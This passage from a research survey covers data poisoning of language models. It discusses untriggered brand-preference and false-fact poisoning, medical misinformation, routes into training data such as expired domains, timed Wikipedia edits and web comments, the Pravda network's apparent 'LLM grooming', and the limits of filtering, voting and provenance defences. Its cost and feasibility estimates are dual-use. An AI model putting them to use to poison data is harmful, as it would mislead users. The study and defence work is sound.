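An attacker may want to change what a model tells everyone, without any trigger, in which case the poison has to compete with any honest documents on the subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests this with short texts that recommend one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. It measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the rival. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to this rate, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The token counts are based on each model's 40 training tokens per parameter.

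| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

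Even here, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the initial effect better than their share of the training data. About 270,000 poisoned tokens moved both the small and the larger model by around 10 points, although the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. Honest text about these companies grows with the dataset, but it probably diluted the poison little because few honest pages state outright which company is better. After fine-tuning, the larger models lost most of the shift, whereas the agent backdoors grew stronger with model size.

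Planting a specific false fact usually takes thousands of documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that it typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more for glaring falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on documents about 40 false facts, accepted 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Both experiments trained finished models further, so the false documents had to override what the models had already learned.

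A model that states a falsehood doesn't always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false claims about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the matching false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on equivalent true documents. Direct questions can also miss damage, since the models still answered some questions correctly even though their choices had shifted towards the false answer.

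### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, but a normal evaluation can miss such poison.

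The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Those benchmarks average over questions from all of medicine, so errors on a few topics hardly change the score. A false claim competes with less unpoisoned text when its topic is rarely mentioned. In Alber and colleagues' count of medical terms in The Pile, depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

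Alber and colleagues proposed screening a model's output instead of its training data. Their method compares medical statements in that output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share caught with the share of alarms that are correct, implies that about one alarm in five was false. The method can be used regardless of where an error came from, but only in subjects whose facts experts have already catalogued. It may also flag a true finding that is too new to be in the database.

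### Getting poison into the training data

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could poison public datasets cheaply. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and many of the domains had expired. They estimated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of either of two large datasets. They also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text by making false edits just before a scheduled copy.

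Public comment sections offer a wider route. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page ends up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

1. The page has a comment section: 3.4%.
2. The comment survives when software extracts the page's text: 71.9%.
3. The page passes the filters for format, language and quality: 5.5%.

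The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated software. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and they tested one set of filters, so other developers' rates may differ. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the experiments, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

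Nepenthes is a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for such pages in FineWeb, a public training dataset. The two web crawls examined had captured 36 of them, and one appeared among the 443 million documents that FineWeb took from those crawls. Filters removed most of the pages, but the paper also reports that text from published poisoning attacks passes such filters about as often as comparable clean text.

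### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be a large-scale attempt to poison language models. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, but according to The Decoder, one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that the intended audience was probably AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming".

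In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that a third of the answers repeated them. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to the chatbots' training data. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so their answers alone don't show whether a model learned a story in training or just looked it up. The stories dated from April 2022 to February 2025. A chatbot that repeated one of the latest in March had almost certainly found it by searching, but the older ones could have come from either source.

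In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, so a search returns mostly the propagandists' pages. This is again the problem of a high local share, but it arises when the chatbot answers rather than when it is trained.

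The two rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different questions and chatbots, and 13 prompts is a small sample. Neither test examined a model's training data. There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but only weak evidence that training is the cause. Researchers could settle this by asking a model the same questions with search switched off. The cause affects the remedy because a developer can exclude a website from search results at once but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

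### Which defences carry over

Filters that look for abnormal variance in a network's features or gradients have difficulty when the poisoned fraction is this small. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 million of them, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. To double the variance along some direction, the poisoned documents would have to lie about 1,000 standard deviations from the rest. Sever also retrains the model after each removal, which for a large language model means repeating the most expensive part of its development.

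A filter must also catch nearly all of the poison. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and an attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to find at least 96% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest documents, it will throw away 2.6 million of them. Hu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about agent backdoors, where the poison can also be ordinary prose with no distinctive format.

A deeper obstacle is that nobody can say what counts as an inlier in human writing. The theory behind the filters assumes that honest data has a known or limited spread around a centre, but honest text includes novels, jokes, outdated science and sincere disagreement. Suppose 100 papers report a newly discovered side effect of a drug that 10,000 older pages call safe. A method that favours the majority could not distinguish those papers from 100 planted falsehoods, and discarding the papers would make the model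 less accurate.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) works out this trade-off in a regression where rare, extreme examples carry part of the true signal. The probability that a clean example exceeds a size u falls as u^(−q), and the learner clips everything above a threshold τ.

1. Clipping removes an honest signal of order τ^(−(q−1)).
2. The poison can still shift the estimate by an amount of order ετ.
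3. The two errors are equal when τ is of order ε^(−1/q), so the total error is of order ε^(1−1/q).
4. The model's extra loss is of the order of the error squared, ε^(2−2/q).

With q = 3 and ε = 0.1%, the extra loss is about 0.0001, ignoring constants. If the signal were not concentrated in rare examples, it would be of order ε², or 0.000001. These figures assume far more data than parameters. If data and parameters grow in proportion, the extra loss is of order ε^(q/(q+2)), or 0.016. Halder and colleagues also trained language models on randomly corrupted text. The drop in quality scaled as a non-integer power of ε, which fits their theory but could have other causes.

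Training separate models on parts of the data and taking a vote avoids any judgement about which documents look normal. However, a certificate against 250 inserted documents requires more than 500 models. If 500 models split 260 billion tokens, each gets 520 million, enough for only about 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The vote would also lose rare facts, because a fact that appears in 100 documents is missing from at least 400 of the models' training data. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, where a vote among 100 models, each trained on 1,000 of 100,000 examples, could in principle certify an answer against nearly 50 insertions, provided that the shared starting model is clean.

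Provenance checks carry over best to language models because they depend on who could have written a text, not on how unusual it is. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Developers could also limit how much any one source contributes, as in learning from batches, though this would not stop comments scattered over thousands of sites. These checks, too, can exclude useful data, since some rare knowledge exists only in forums and comment threads.

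Developers have the advantage of moving last. The strong adversary in the theory sees all the data before acting, but someone who posts poisoned text on the web must do so before the developer collects, inspects and trains on it. To limit the harm from poison that gets through, Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions and having software or a person check risky commands before they run. Such a check can stop a harmful command even if nobody knows the trigger, but it doesn't stop poison that only causes the model to give false answers.
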